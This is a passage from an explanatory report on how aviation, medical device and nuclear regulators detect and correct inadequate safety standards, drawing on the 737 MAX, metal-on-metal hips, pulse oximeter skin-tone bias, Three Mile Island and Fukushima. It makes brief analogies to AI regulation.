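On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It required airlines to add a procedure to their flight manuals for dealing with a stabiliser that moved because of a false sensor reading. The directive did not name MCAS, and it left the design unchanged while Boeing worked on new software.

In an analysis dated 3 December, the FAA estimated that if nobody corrected the design, a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft would have roughly 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The public learned of this a year later, at a hearing of the House committee.

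The estimate covered decades of flying by a fleet that mostly did not exist yet, so it was a weaker argument for grounding the aircraft than it sounds. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years and the risk was the same every year, the chance of another such crash in the next three months among the roughly 350 aircraft in service that winter was about 1%. The FAA judged that the new procedure would control the risk until Boeing's software was ready.

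The second crash came after 14 weeks. The estimate was probably much too low, or the FAA had relied too heavily on the procedure, though a 1% event can happen. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required. They then could not turn the stabiliser back by hand, apparently because the aircraft was flying too fast, and MCAS activated again after they restored the power.

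China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, and many other countries soon followed. The FAA said on 12 March that it had found no basis for doing the same, but it grounded the aircraft the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data showing that the crashed aircraft's path resembled the Lion Air flight's. The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and never overpower the pilots.

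### Which safeguards worked before anyone died?

The unsafe-feature finding did not stop any of these three designs. It may have stopped other unsafe designs, because a design that the FAA makes a company change before certification never appears in an accident report. Special conditions required Boeing to address the danger of thermal runaway, but it did not do so well enough. The FAA did not apply special conditions to MCAS because it had not fully understood how novel the system was. They could not have helped with the MD-11's insulation, because both the material and the test it passed were ordinary.

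The order that grounded the 787 was the clearest success before any deaths. That decision was easier than the one about the 737 MAX because two batteries had visibly failed within ten days, Boeing's prediction was plainly wrong, and only about 50 aircraft were in service. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had one accident, a plausible procedure for pilots and a much larger fleet to ground. These differences help explain why it did not ground the MAX then, but 189 people had already died, and the FAA's own analysis predicted more crashes.

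The ground fires of the 1990s show that minor incidents help only if someone with authority acts on them. McDonnell Douglas drew the right conclusion from the fires, changed its own material and told its customers before the Swissair crash. The FAA could have made the replacement compulsory in 1996 if it had treated the fires as evidence of an unsafe condition. The removal of AN-26 went better because the FAA by then had a realistic test and could identify a dangerous material in a laboratory without waiting for a crash.

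The independent investigators did some of their most useful work on standards and assumptions, which someone checking compliance would have taken for granted. They usually start only after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't have to be a fatal accident. The NTSB investigated the Boston battery because of a fire in an empty aircraft.

### The 2020 reform and later rules

Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command, and sets penalties for knowingly withholding it. It also gives the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf.

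The act addresses the guidance separately, by requiring the FAA to write new rules within two years. Under these rules, a company that makes a significant change to an existing airliner must assess how failures would affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. It must also give the FAA the data and assumptions behind its assessment, which would let officials question a figure such as four seconds before accepting conclusions based on it.

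The FAA published a broader rule on system safety assessments in August 2024, and it took effect that September. Under the rule, if a hidden fault could leave an airliner one further failure away from catastrophe, the manufacturer has to show that adding more protection is impractical, and then meet limits on the probability of both failures. This closes a gap, but it would not by itself have corrected the assessment of MCAS, where the main error was overestimating how well pilots would respond.

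Another rule, from April 2024, requires the main aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system, a continuing process for finding hazards, reducing the risks and checking whether the measures work. This process could reveal a hazard that no specific standard mentions, if the company looks hard enough. The rule is in force, but existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply fully.

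The rule on safety assessments has been in force throughout 2026, but it mainly affects new applications. A company that applied to certify a new airliner just before the rule took effect could still receive a certificate under the older version in September 2029, unless the FAA decides otherwise.

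## How do medical device regulators handle inadequate standards?

Inadequate standards are harder to detect for medical devices than for aircraft, where a crash often reveals the problem. Devices usually fail one patient at a time, and many of those patients were already ill, so an inadequate standard can last for decades before anyone sees the pattern. In the United States, the usual route to market also lets a manufacturer sell a device without directly proving that it is safe.

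### Clearance by comparison

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates American medical devices under a 1976 law. The riskiest devices normally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices that need a review take a quicker route, named after section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.

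The benchmark is therefore another product, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older one. Some of these chains go back to devices sold before the 1976 law, when manufacturers did not need the FDA's permission. Small differences can also add up until the latest device has little in common with the first. Google DeepMind's clause about competitors' models carries a similar risk.

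A predicate can be a device that its maker has recalled, unless the FDA took it off the market or a court ruled against it. In 1999 Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, a synthetic sling for urinary incontinence, because of complications. Ethicon had already cited ProteGen as a predicate for its own sling, which stayed on sale. The FDA later concluded that clinical trials supported slings of Ethicon's general type, so a bad predicate does not prove that its successors are bad. But the comparison with ProteGen contributed nothing to that evidence.

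In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the weakness. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed, and she blamed a defective lead, the wire that connects the pacemaker to the heart. Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the lead protected the company from her lawsuit. The Court let the suit go ahead, partly because the FDA had never required any particular design and had only found the lead equivalent to older ones. The Court said the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". An average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a premarket approval.

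The FDA cleared that lead in 1982, and Congress tightened the comparison in 1990. But in 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, still reached much the same conclusion as the Court. In a report requested by the FDA, the committee found that the 510(k) route could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness while equivalence remained the criterion. It recommended designing a new system instead of repairing the old one, but said it was not suggesting that devices already on the market were generally unsafe. The FDA replied that it was open to improving the route but did not think it should be abolished.

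The route still exists. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists guidance on how to choose a predicate and on the evidence the agency expects for implants. The best defence of the route is that years of use by many patients amount to a long trial of the device, but this is a good argument only if somebody has recorded how those patients fared.

### Metal-on-metal hips

In an artificial hip, a ball turns inside a cup. When both are metal, wear can release particles of cobalt and chromium that damage the surrounding tissue, and the patient may need a second operation, called a revision. In 2005 the FDA cleared one such hip, DePuy's ASR XL, through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial. A 2013 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices.

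Metal-on-metal hip implants were officially in the highest risk class. But the FDA had never set a date after which older types of implant in that class would need premarket approval, so manufacturers could keep using the 510(k) pathway.

The warning came from joint registries, which record each hip implant and any later revision. Australia's registry reported in 2007 that ASR hips were failing unusually often. DePuy recalled them worldwide in August 2010, citing data from the registry for England and Wales, where about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed revision within five years. Researchers using the same registry reported in 2012 that the problem went beyond one brand. Among younger women, the five-year revision rate was 6.1% for metal-on-metal hips with 46 mm heads and 1.6% for metal-on-plastic hips with 28 mm heads.

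Few surgeons could have discovered this from their own patients. If a surgeon implants 20 hips, each with a 13% chance of needing revision within five years, there is about an even chance that two or fewer will need revision, which the surgeon could easily attribute to bad luck. A registry with thousands of patients can compare models and rule out luck.

In May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hip implants to study patients who already had them. In February 2016 it required premarket approval for the main types, 40 years after the law that created the category. No manufacturer now has that approval for a metal-on-metal total hip replacement.

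### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter usually clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light differently from blood that does not, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light. Doctors use the reading to decide how much oxygen to give, and during the Covid-19 pandemic patients at home used it to decide when to go to hospital.

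The manufacturer tests accuracy on healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff compare the oximeter's readings with samples of arterial blood. FDA's 2013 guidance, *Pulse Oximeters*, recommended at least 10 volunteers and 200 pairs of measurements. At least two of the volunteers, or 15% of them if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented". It also recommended comparing the device with a predicate.

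The FDA was responding to a known problem. Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues date the first reports of pulse oximeters performing poorly on darker skin to nearly 40 years ago, in a commentary summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2005 Bickler and colleagues reported that some oximeters read too high in healthy dark-skinned volunteers, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*. Such readings are dangerous because they can hide a patient's need for oxygen.

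#### A test that averaged the error away

The test's main result is called A<sub>rms</sub>. Testers calculate it by squaring the difference between each oximeter reading and its blood measurement, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The typical limit in the 2013 guidance was 3.0 percentage points for a finger clip and 3.5 for some other sensors. The FDA explained in a 2023 discussion paper that an A<sub>rms</sub> of 3 generally means that about 95% of readings fell within 6 points of the true value.

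Suppose an oximeter is right on average for eight light-skinned volunteers but reads 3 points too high for two dark-skinned ones, and everyone's readings also have a random error of 2 points. With equal numbers of readings from each person, the result is:

> A<sub>rms</sub> = √(2² + 0.2 × 3²) = √5.8 ≈ 2.4 points

The device passes comfortably. Its average error in the two dark-skinned volunteers could rise to 5 points before the figure reached the limit of 3.0. Squaring the errors also removes their sign, so dangerously high readings count the same as readings that are too low.

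A tester who compared the two groups separately would still have too few people. Suppose the average error varies by about 1.5 points between people with the same skin tone. The difference between the average of two people and the average of eight would then vary randomly by about 1.2 points, so a real bias of 1.5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024) based its sample size on the FDA and ISO recommendations and concluded that this did not give enough statistical power to assess the effect of skin pigmentation fully.

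#### What hospital records showed

In December 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan reported a study that used hospital records to compare oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured directly in arterial blood. Staff often take both measurements in very ill patients. The researchers paired measurements taken within 10 minutes of each other. Among pairs where the oximeter showed 92–96%, which looks fairly safe, they counted how often the blood sample showed less than 88%. They called this occult hypoxemia, or hidden low oxygen.

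| Records | Hidden low oxygen, Black patients | Hidden low oxygen, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 11.7% (88 of 749 measurements) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

The Michigan figures barely changed when the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation. The study used race as a stand-in for skin colour, and it could not show which devices were worst because it combined many models of oximeter. But *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same kind of gap on general wards at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2019.

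How much harm the errors caused is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of many such studies, concluded that Black patients probably have more hidden low oxygen than white patients. Patients with hidden low oxygen also fared worse than others. However, the studies were too few and their methods too varied for firm conclusions about whether the higher rate of hidden low oxygen led to worse outcomes for Black patients.

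#### Why more passes would not have revealed it

If 100 manufacturers had run the 2013 test on biased oximeters like the invented one, nearly all would have passed. Each pass would have been accurate, but all of them together would have provided no more information about skin tone than the first. Similarly, extending a clean safety record adds no information about a danger nobody is measuring.

The raw data could have been more useful if somebody had recorded skin tone consistently and combined the results across tests. A hundred tests with two dark-skinned volunteers each would include 200 such people. If they were compared with 800 lighter-skinned volunteers, chance would move the difference between the groups by only about 0.1 points. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found eight laboratory studies on healthy volunteers between 1976 and 2023,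 with 438 people in total, and only three of the studies evaluated skin tone.

Manufacturers may not have followed even the 2013 recommendation. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere studied FDA clearance summaries, and Sleep Review reports that only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A summary can leave out details of a test, so the missing terms do not prove that the other manufacturers tested only light-skinned people.

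Better adherence would not have solved the problem. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, summarises one clearance file in which the manufacturer tested 12 volunteers. Six were dark-skinned, three times the recommended minimum, but the summary gives a single A<sub>rms</sub> of 2.08 for the whole group. That figure does not show whether the device worked as well for the dark-skinned volunteers as for the other six.

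Hospitals' fault reports did not reveal the pattern either. In slides for its 2022 advisory panel, the FDA counted three reports of inaccurate readings that mentioned African American race and three that mentioned skin pigmentation. A nurse who sees 94% on the screen has no reason to report a fault unless a blood sample contradicts the reading. The 72-hour incident reports that Illinois will require from AI developers have the same limitation, since a developer can report only incidents that somebody has noticed.

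#### The proposed replacement

The FDA warned doctors and patients about the limits of oximeters in February 2021. It then funded two hospital studies, held two meetings of outside experts and published its discussion paper. On 7 January 2025, it issued new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*.

| | 2013 guidance | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
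| Pairs of measurements | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Skin tone | At least two "darkly pigmented" people, or 15% if that is more | At least 25% of volunteers in each of three bands of a ten-point skin-tone scale |
| Overall error (A<sub>rms</sub>) | Typically up to 3.0 or 3.5 points, depending on the sensor | Under 3 points, with statistical confidence |
| Difference in average error between skin tones | No limit | Under 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and under 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

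The change in the last row is the most important, because a manufacturer could no longer use good results in one group to hide a large error in another. The larger sample makes the comparison between groups reliable enough to be useful.

The draft may still be too lenient. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five oximeter models that England's health service had given to Covid patients at home. The researchers compared 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 intensive care patients and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on race. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with dark skin than for one with light skin at the same true saturation.

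That is enough to matter because patients were told to seek medical help when the reading fell to 94% or lower, and many readings were close to that line. When a patient's true saturation was 92% or less, the devices showed more than 94% far more often in people with dark skin. This miss rate was 7.6–62.2% for dark skin and 1.2–26.9% for light skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common in dark-skinned patients. A<sub>rms</sub> showed no clear pattern across skin tones because random error dominated it.

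Under the FDA's draft, a device whose average error differed by slightly less than 1.5 points between skin tones could still pass if the manufacturer had enough data. Martin and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may need a stricter limit. The patients in their study were critically ill, and poor circulation can make the bias worse, so the same devices might perform better at home. But the FDA's test uses healthy volunteers, so a device may perform better in the test than it does for the patients who need it most.

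The draft was still not final in October 2026. The FDA lists the final version as a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, meaning it will publish the guidance if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The 2013 guidance remains in place until then. Both documents are recommendations, so a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the law.

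The international standard changed sooner. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April, requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the limit for A<sub>rms</sub> and requires manufacturers to determine the difference in bias. The sample it requires may still be much smaller than the FDA's. According to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a 2025 draft of the standard called for at least 24 people, six of them in the three darkest categories.

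Neither document removes the old oximeters from hospitals. The FDA expects some existing models to meet the new criteria without major changes. If a manufacturer submits data showing that such a model performs comparably across skin tones, the agency plans to review its new label within 30 days. This encourages manufacturers to retest, but one whose device would fail has little reason to volunteer.

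### How the FDA can correct a standard

The FDA has stronger powers than guidance, but they suit some kinds of inadequacy better than others.

The FDA can formally recognise all or part of a standard written by an outside body. A manufacturer can then declare that its device conforms to the standard instead of submitting all the underlying test data. The FDA recognised the ISO oximeter standard, so ISO's choice of test also influenced what American manufacturers did. The FDA can withdraw recognition if a standard is no longer appropriate. This can stop new devices from relying on a weak standard, but the agency then needs something better to replace it.

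Special controls are binding requirements, such as performance tests, label warnings or patient registries, for a type of moderate-risk device. The FDA set them for a new category of monitor that parents can buy to measure a baby's pulse and blood oxygen. If it made the skin-tone test a special control for ordinary oximeters, manufacturers could no longer treat that test as optional.

The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device after it goes on sale if the device's failure could seriously harm patients. The agency used this power for metal-on-metal hip implants. Such orders are useful when the agency suspects that a standard is inadequate but lacks the data to write a better one. For pulse oximeters, the agency instead worked with universities and paid for the studies itself.

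Recalls work best when a particular product has an identifiable fault. Most are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death. In 2015 Covidien recalled oximeters because missing segments on the display could make one number look like another. FDA slides list more than 317,000 devices affected by that recall. The skin-tone bias was harder to address through recalls because it affected many brands to different degrees and the devices had passed the accepted test. Recalling them all would also have left hospitals without a useful, if imperfect, tool.

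### Notified bodies and common specifications in the EU

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a higher-risk device chooses and pays a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess such devices. This arrangement resembles the one in Illinois. But the notified body must also judge adequacy, because it checks the device against the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires the risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits.

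Manufacturers often rely on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has accepted as a way to show compliance with the law. A device that meets one is presumed to satisfy the parts of the law that the standard covers. If a country thinks a standard falls short, it can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw that presumption.

The Commission can also write its own requirements, called common specifications, if no harmonised standard exists, if the existing ones are insufficient, or if there is a public health concern to address. Manufacturers must follow these unless they can justify another solution that is at least as safe and effective. In 2022 the Commission used this power for coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers and other products that have no medical purpose but pose similar risks to medical devices. The EU AI Act gives it a similar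 power over AI standards.

If a national authority finds that a device poses an unacceptable risk, it must require the manufacturer to fix the problem, even if the device is certified. If the manufacturer fails to act, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the device. Other countries and the Commission can challenge the decision. Authorities can also take precautionary measures against a whole category of devices. An earlier EU directive, from 1993, required a country that withdrew a device to say whether the cause was "shortcomings in the standards themselves".

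These powers depend on information that the EU has been slow to collect in one place. Since 28 May 2026, companies have had to use the first four parts of Eudamed, a European database of manufacturers, devices, certificates and enforcement, but these do not include the part for reports of serious incidents. Some older devices can stay on sale under certificates from the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028 if their manufacturers meet certain conditions.

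In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, largely because certification had become slow and expensive. The proposal would replace the fixed five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews and let manufacturers update some safety reports less often. This might give notified bodies more time for risky devices. It would also mean fewer fixed occasions when someone must review the accumulated evidence, so the periodic reviews would have to be good. The changes needed the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments.

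### How long the corrections took

| | ASR XL hip | Pulse oximeters |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 2007, from Australia's registry | 1980s, with laboratory confirmation in 2005 |
| Evidence from many patients | 2007–2010, from joint registries | December 2020, from hospital records |
| First major response | Worldwide recall by DePuy, August 2010 | FDA safety warning, February 2021 |
| Stricter American requirements | February 2016 | Draft in January 2025, not final in October 2026 |

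The hip was recalled about three years after a registry's warning. For oximeters, 15 years passed between the 2005 laboratory results and the Michigan study, and nearly six years after that study, final guidance still hasn't been issued. Part of the difference is that revisions are easy to count and a registry links each one to a particular model. An oximeter's error can be detected only by comparing its reading with a blood sample, and the records from 2014–15 had existed for years before the Michigan team used them to look for a racial gap.

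Large amounts of outcome data can therefore expose a weak standard, but only after many patients have used a device that met it. That is a lot of harm to accept even for a hip implant or an oximeter. A regulator cannot wait for failures to accumulate when the hazard could kill thousands of people in one event.

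## How do nuclear regulators handle inadequate standards?

Reactors seldom melt down, but a single meltdown can force whole towns to evacuate. Nuclear regulators therefore have to decide in advance what a plant should be able to withstand, often with little evidence. The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011 showed that regulators had sometimes required too little of plants.

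### The design basis and defence in depth

A reactor's design basis is the set of events that the plant must withstand without a dangerous release of radiation. It might include an earthquake of a stated strength, a flood of a stated height and the break of a large pipe. The designer calculates how the safety equipment would perform in each event, and the regulator reviews the calculations. Inspectors later check that the equipment is in place and works.

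Someone has to decide how severe an event a nuclear plant must be designed to withstand. Anything worse is "beyond the design basis", and for decades many regulators required little preparation for it. A plant designed for a three-metre wave can therefore meet every requirement and still be unable to withstand a ten-metre one.

Engineers know that such lists are incomplete, so they also use defence in depth, which means independent layers of protection in case one fails. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels:

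1. Sound design, construction and maintenance prevent faults.
2. Monitoring and control systems catch a fault before it becomes an accident.
3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, control the accidents in the design basis.
4. If an accident goes beyond the design basis, operators use whatever still works to limit the damage and protect the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor.
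5. Emergency services protect the public from any radioactive material that escapes.

The layers help only if one event can't disable them all. Suppose a plant has three layers, each of which fails once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million emergencies. But if one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables all three, the plant's defences fail about once in 1,000 emergencies, and improving any single layer makes almost no difference.

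### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island's second reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instruments led the operators to believe the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported that October. It found that the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe. The regulations were so long and complex that most of the effort people put into safety went into complying with them.

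Time's *Energy* reported that the operators' training programme met the NRC's standards, but that the commission found those standards "shallow" and "inadequate for responding to the accident". The plant's owner had also broken some rules, and the NRC proposed to fine it $155,000, the legal maximum. Even if the owner had followed every rule, the operators would still have been badly trained.

The NRC's design basis concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, where automatic equipment has to react within seconds. The NRC had paid less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly and depend more on what the operators do. It also reserved its strictest reviews for "safety-related" equipment. Neither the relief valve nor the second valve behind it, which could block a leak, qualified, because each was exempted on the grounds that the other was there.

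The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* criticised the NRC for being "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it did not put safety first. If a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could license each plant without solving it, so an inadequate standard did not have to delay any single application.

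In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

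### Fukushima Daiichi

Fukushima Daiichi stood on Japan's Pacific coast, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran it. The ground around its first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO's estimates of the highest tsunami changed several times:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The wave seen at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960 | 3.1 m | The original design |
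| 2002 | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m | Minor changes |
| 2008 | A trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | 15.7 m | Asked the engineers' society to review the method |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data on tides and the seabed | 6.1 m | Raised the motors of some cooling pumps |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 15 m | |

The original figure came from historical records, which included no large tsunamis at the site itself. That absence was weak evidence, because 400 years of good records without a large tsunami would, by the rule of three, be compatible with one about every 130 years. The IAEA points out that earthquakes of around magnitude 9 had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, in similar geological settings, shortly before the first reactor received its licence. TEPCO did not consider such an earthquake off Fukushima.

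TEPCO's 2008 calculation instead assumed that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima with no record of one. A government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had reached that conclusion in 2002. The calculated wave flooded the main buildings.

Other studies found a lower risk. *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Omoto, 2016) lists one from 2006 which estimated that a 10-metre tsunami would occur about once in 100,000 years. At that rate, the chance of one during the plant's 40 years of operation would have been about 1 in 2,500. Like Boeing's estimate for its batteries, this was more likely a bad estimate than a good one followed by very bad luck.

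#### What the water did

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut the plant off from the power grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, the emergency diesel generators started, and the safety systems worked as designed. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. It flooded generators, batteries and switchgear, and wrecked the pumps that carried heat to the sea.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling for days. The operators had lost power and most of their instruments, and TEPCO's guidelines for severe accidents assumed that power would soon return. The fuel in all three reactors melted, hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. One generator at the sixth reactor survived the flood and kept the fifth and sixth reactors cool.

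The first three levels of defence had failed together, and the fourth relied on much of the equipment the flood had destroyed. An IAEA mission to Japan in 2011 concluded that there had been too little defence in depth against tsunamis.

#### Why the new estimate did not become a requirement

TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), both thought the larger estimate needed more study. TEPCO took no interim precautions in response to it, and NISA did not ask for any. TEPCO told NISA about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

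The IAEA found that Japan had no requirement to reassess external hazards during a plant's lifetime. Guidelines issued in 2006 covered earthquakes in some detail but tsunamis only briefly and in general terms. NISA, the regulator, asked companies to check existing plants against those guidelines, and TEPCO had not finished five years later. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that TEPCO had privately postponed completion until 2016. NISA knew that some plants needed strengthening but left it to the companies to act.

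The parliamentary commission called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and attributed it to more than slow science. It believed TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, since strengthening a plant could look like an admission that it had been unsafe. The commission also criticised the engineers' society's method, saying that electric companies had been improperly involved in writing it and that NISA, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, had adopted it as a standard without checking whether it was valid.

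NISA's inspectors could have done little about any of this. The law fixed the type and frequency of their inspections, and they had limited ability to look beyond that scope. An international review team noted the problem in 2007 and also found that Japan had no legal rules for accidents beyond the design basis, because the authorities considered the plants "adequately safe". The Illinois auditor would have a similarly narrow task, with a developer's framework in place of the inspection list.

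#### Would acting on it have helped?

Japanese courts have been less critical than the parliamentary commission. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of negligence, partly because it did not think the 2002 forecast was reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant. The Supreme Court upheld the remaining acquittals in 2025. In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the government was not liable to people who had lost their homes. The majority reasoned that NISA would probably have ordered a sea wall designed for the calculated wave, and that the real tsunami would have flooded the plant anyway because it was larger and came from more directions. The dissenting judge thought watertight doors and other protection for the equipment could have prevented the accident.

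Events at two other plants support the dissenting judge. At Tokai Daini, further south, the operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The 2011 wave was higher than the old wall but lower than the new one. Water leaked in through unfinished openings and stopped one of the three generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. At Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake, the original estimate had also been about 3 metres, but the owner had built the plant nearly 15 metres above the sea. Both companies did more than NISA required, and their reactors shut down safely.

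### Applying new standards to old plants

In September 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. A new law let the authority apply revised standards to plants that already had licences. In 2013 it introduced stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis, power cuts and severe accidents, which existing reactors had to meet before restarting.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has used its power to apply new standards to existing reactors even when doing so was expensive for the industry. In 2019 it refused to give companies more time to build backup control facilities for use after a terrorist attack, and in March 2020 a reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its facility was late. In November 2024 the authority rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because the regulator could not rule out an active fault underneath.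 The reactor had run for more than 20 years under the older rules.

Many countries also use periodic safety reviews, usually every ten years. The operator compares the plant with current standards and knowledge, not only the rules in force when it was built, and the regulator decides which improvements the operator must make. In France, the latest reviews aim to bring reactors from the 1970s and 1980s closer to the safety level of the newest design. An old plant may never match a new one, because nobody can rebuild its foundations, so the reviews usually lead to whatever improvements are practicable.

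A required review may not cover the right subject. Japan had required a review every ten years since 2003, but it did not have to include dangers from outside the plant, so TEPCO could complete one without asking whether 3.1 metres was still a sensible figure. Since December 2013, operators have had to reassess their safety margins and submit plans for improvement. Ten years is also a long interval if the evidence changes quickly. It may suit a reactor that runs for 60 years, but an AI model could be obsolete long before its first review.

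### The American backfit rule

The United States does not require periodic safety reviews of this kind. The NRC relies on continuous inspection, and it can order changes to particular plants or write new rules for all of them. Its power to change the requirements for an existing plant is subject to the backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations. A backfit is a change to a licensed plant, or to the way its owner runs it, that results from a new or revised requirement. The eCFR's *Backfitting* sets out when the NRC has to justify the cost:

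| Reason for the change | Must the benefit justify the cost? |
|---|---|
| To improve safety beyond adequate protection | Yes, and the increase in protection must also be substantial |
| To make the plant comply with existing rules, its licence or its owner's written commitments | No |
| To ensure adequate protection of the public | No, and the NRC must require the change |
| To define or redefine what counts as adequate protection | No |

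If there are several ways to reach adequate protection, the plant's owner can normally choose the cheapest. If the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost, as long as the one it picks gives adequate protection.

A court established the distinction between the first row and the others. The NRC added the cost test in 1985, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* summarises the 1987 ruling that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, but may consider it for improvements beyond that level. The NRC (1998) described the version it adopted in 1988 as substantially the same as the rule then in effect, and the main tests remain in place today.

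The NRC has never defined "adequate protection" with a number. In 1988 it said it would presume that a plant that complies with its regulations is adequately safe. To overcome this presumption, someone must present significant new information or show that the regulations miss an important safety issue. A commenter quoted in the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* relied on this presumption to oppose new requirements for extreme events.

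The presumption gives companies some certainty, since without it an official could reopen any design at any time. But it resembles the attitude the Kemeny Commission had criticised nine years earlier.

#### How the cost test depends on the risk estimate

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 billion, and a $15 million change would halve that chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the usual discount for future benefits. The expected benefit is:

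> 0.5 × 1/100,000 × $100 billion = $500,000 a year

Over the 20 years the plant has left to run, that adds up to $10 million, so the change fails the test. If the true chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, the benefit is $100 million and the change passes easily. The cost test is only as reliable as the risk estimate, and a plant with an inadequate design basis may well have a bad estimate too. For example, TEPCO's 2006 study would have made it hard to justify spending much on protection against a 10-metre wave.

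### The American response to Fukushima

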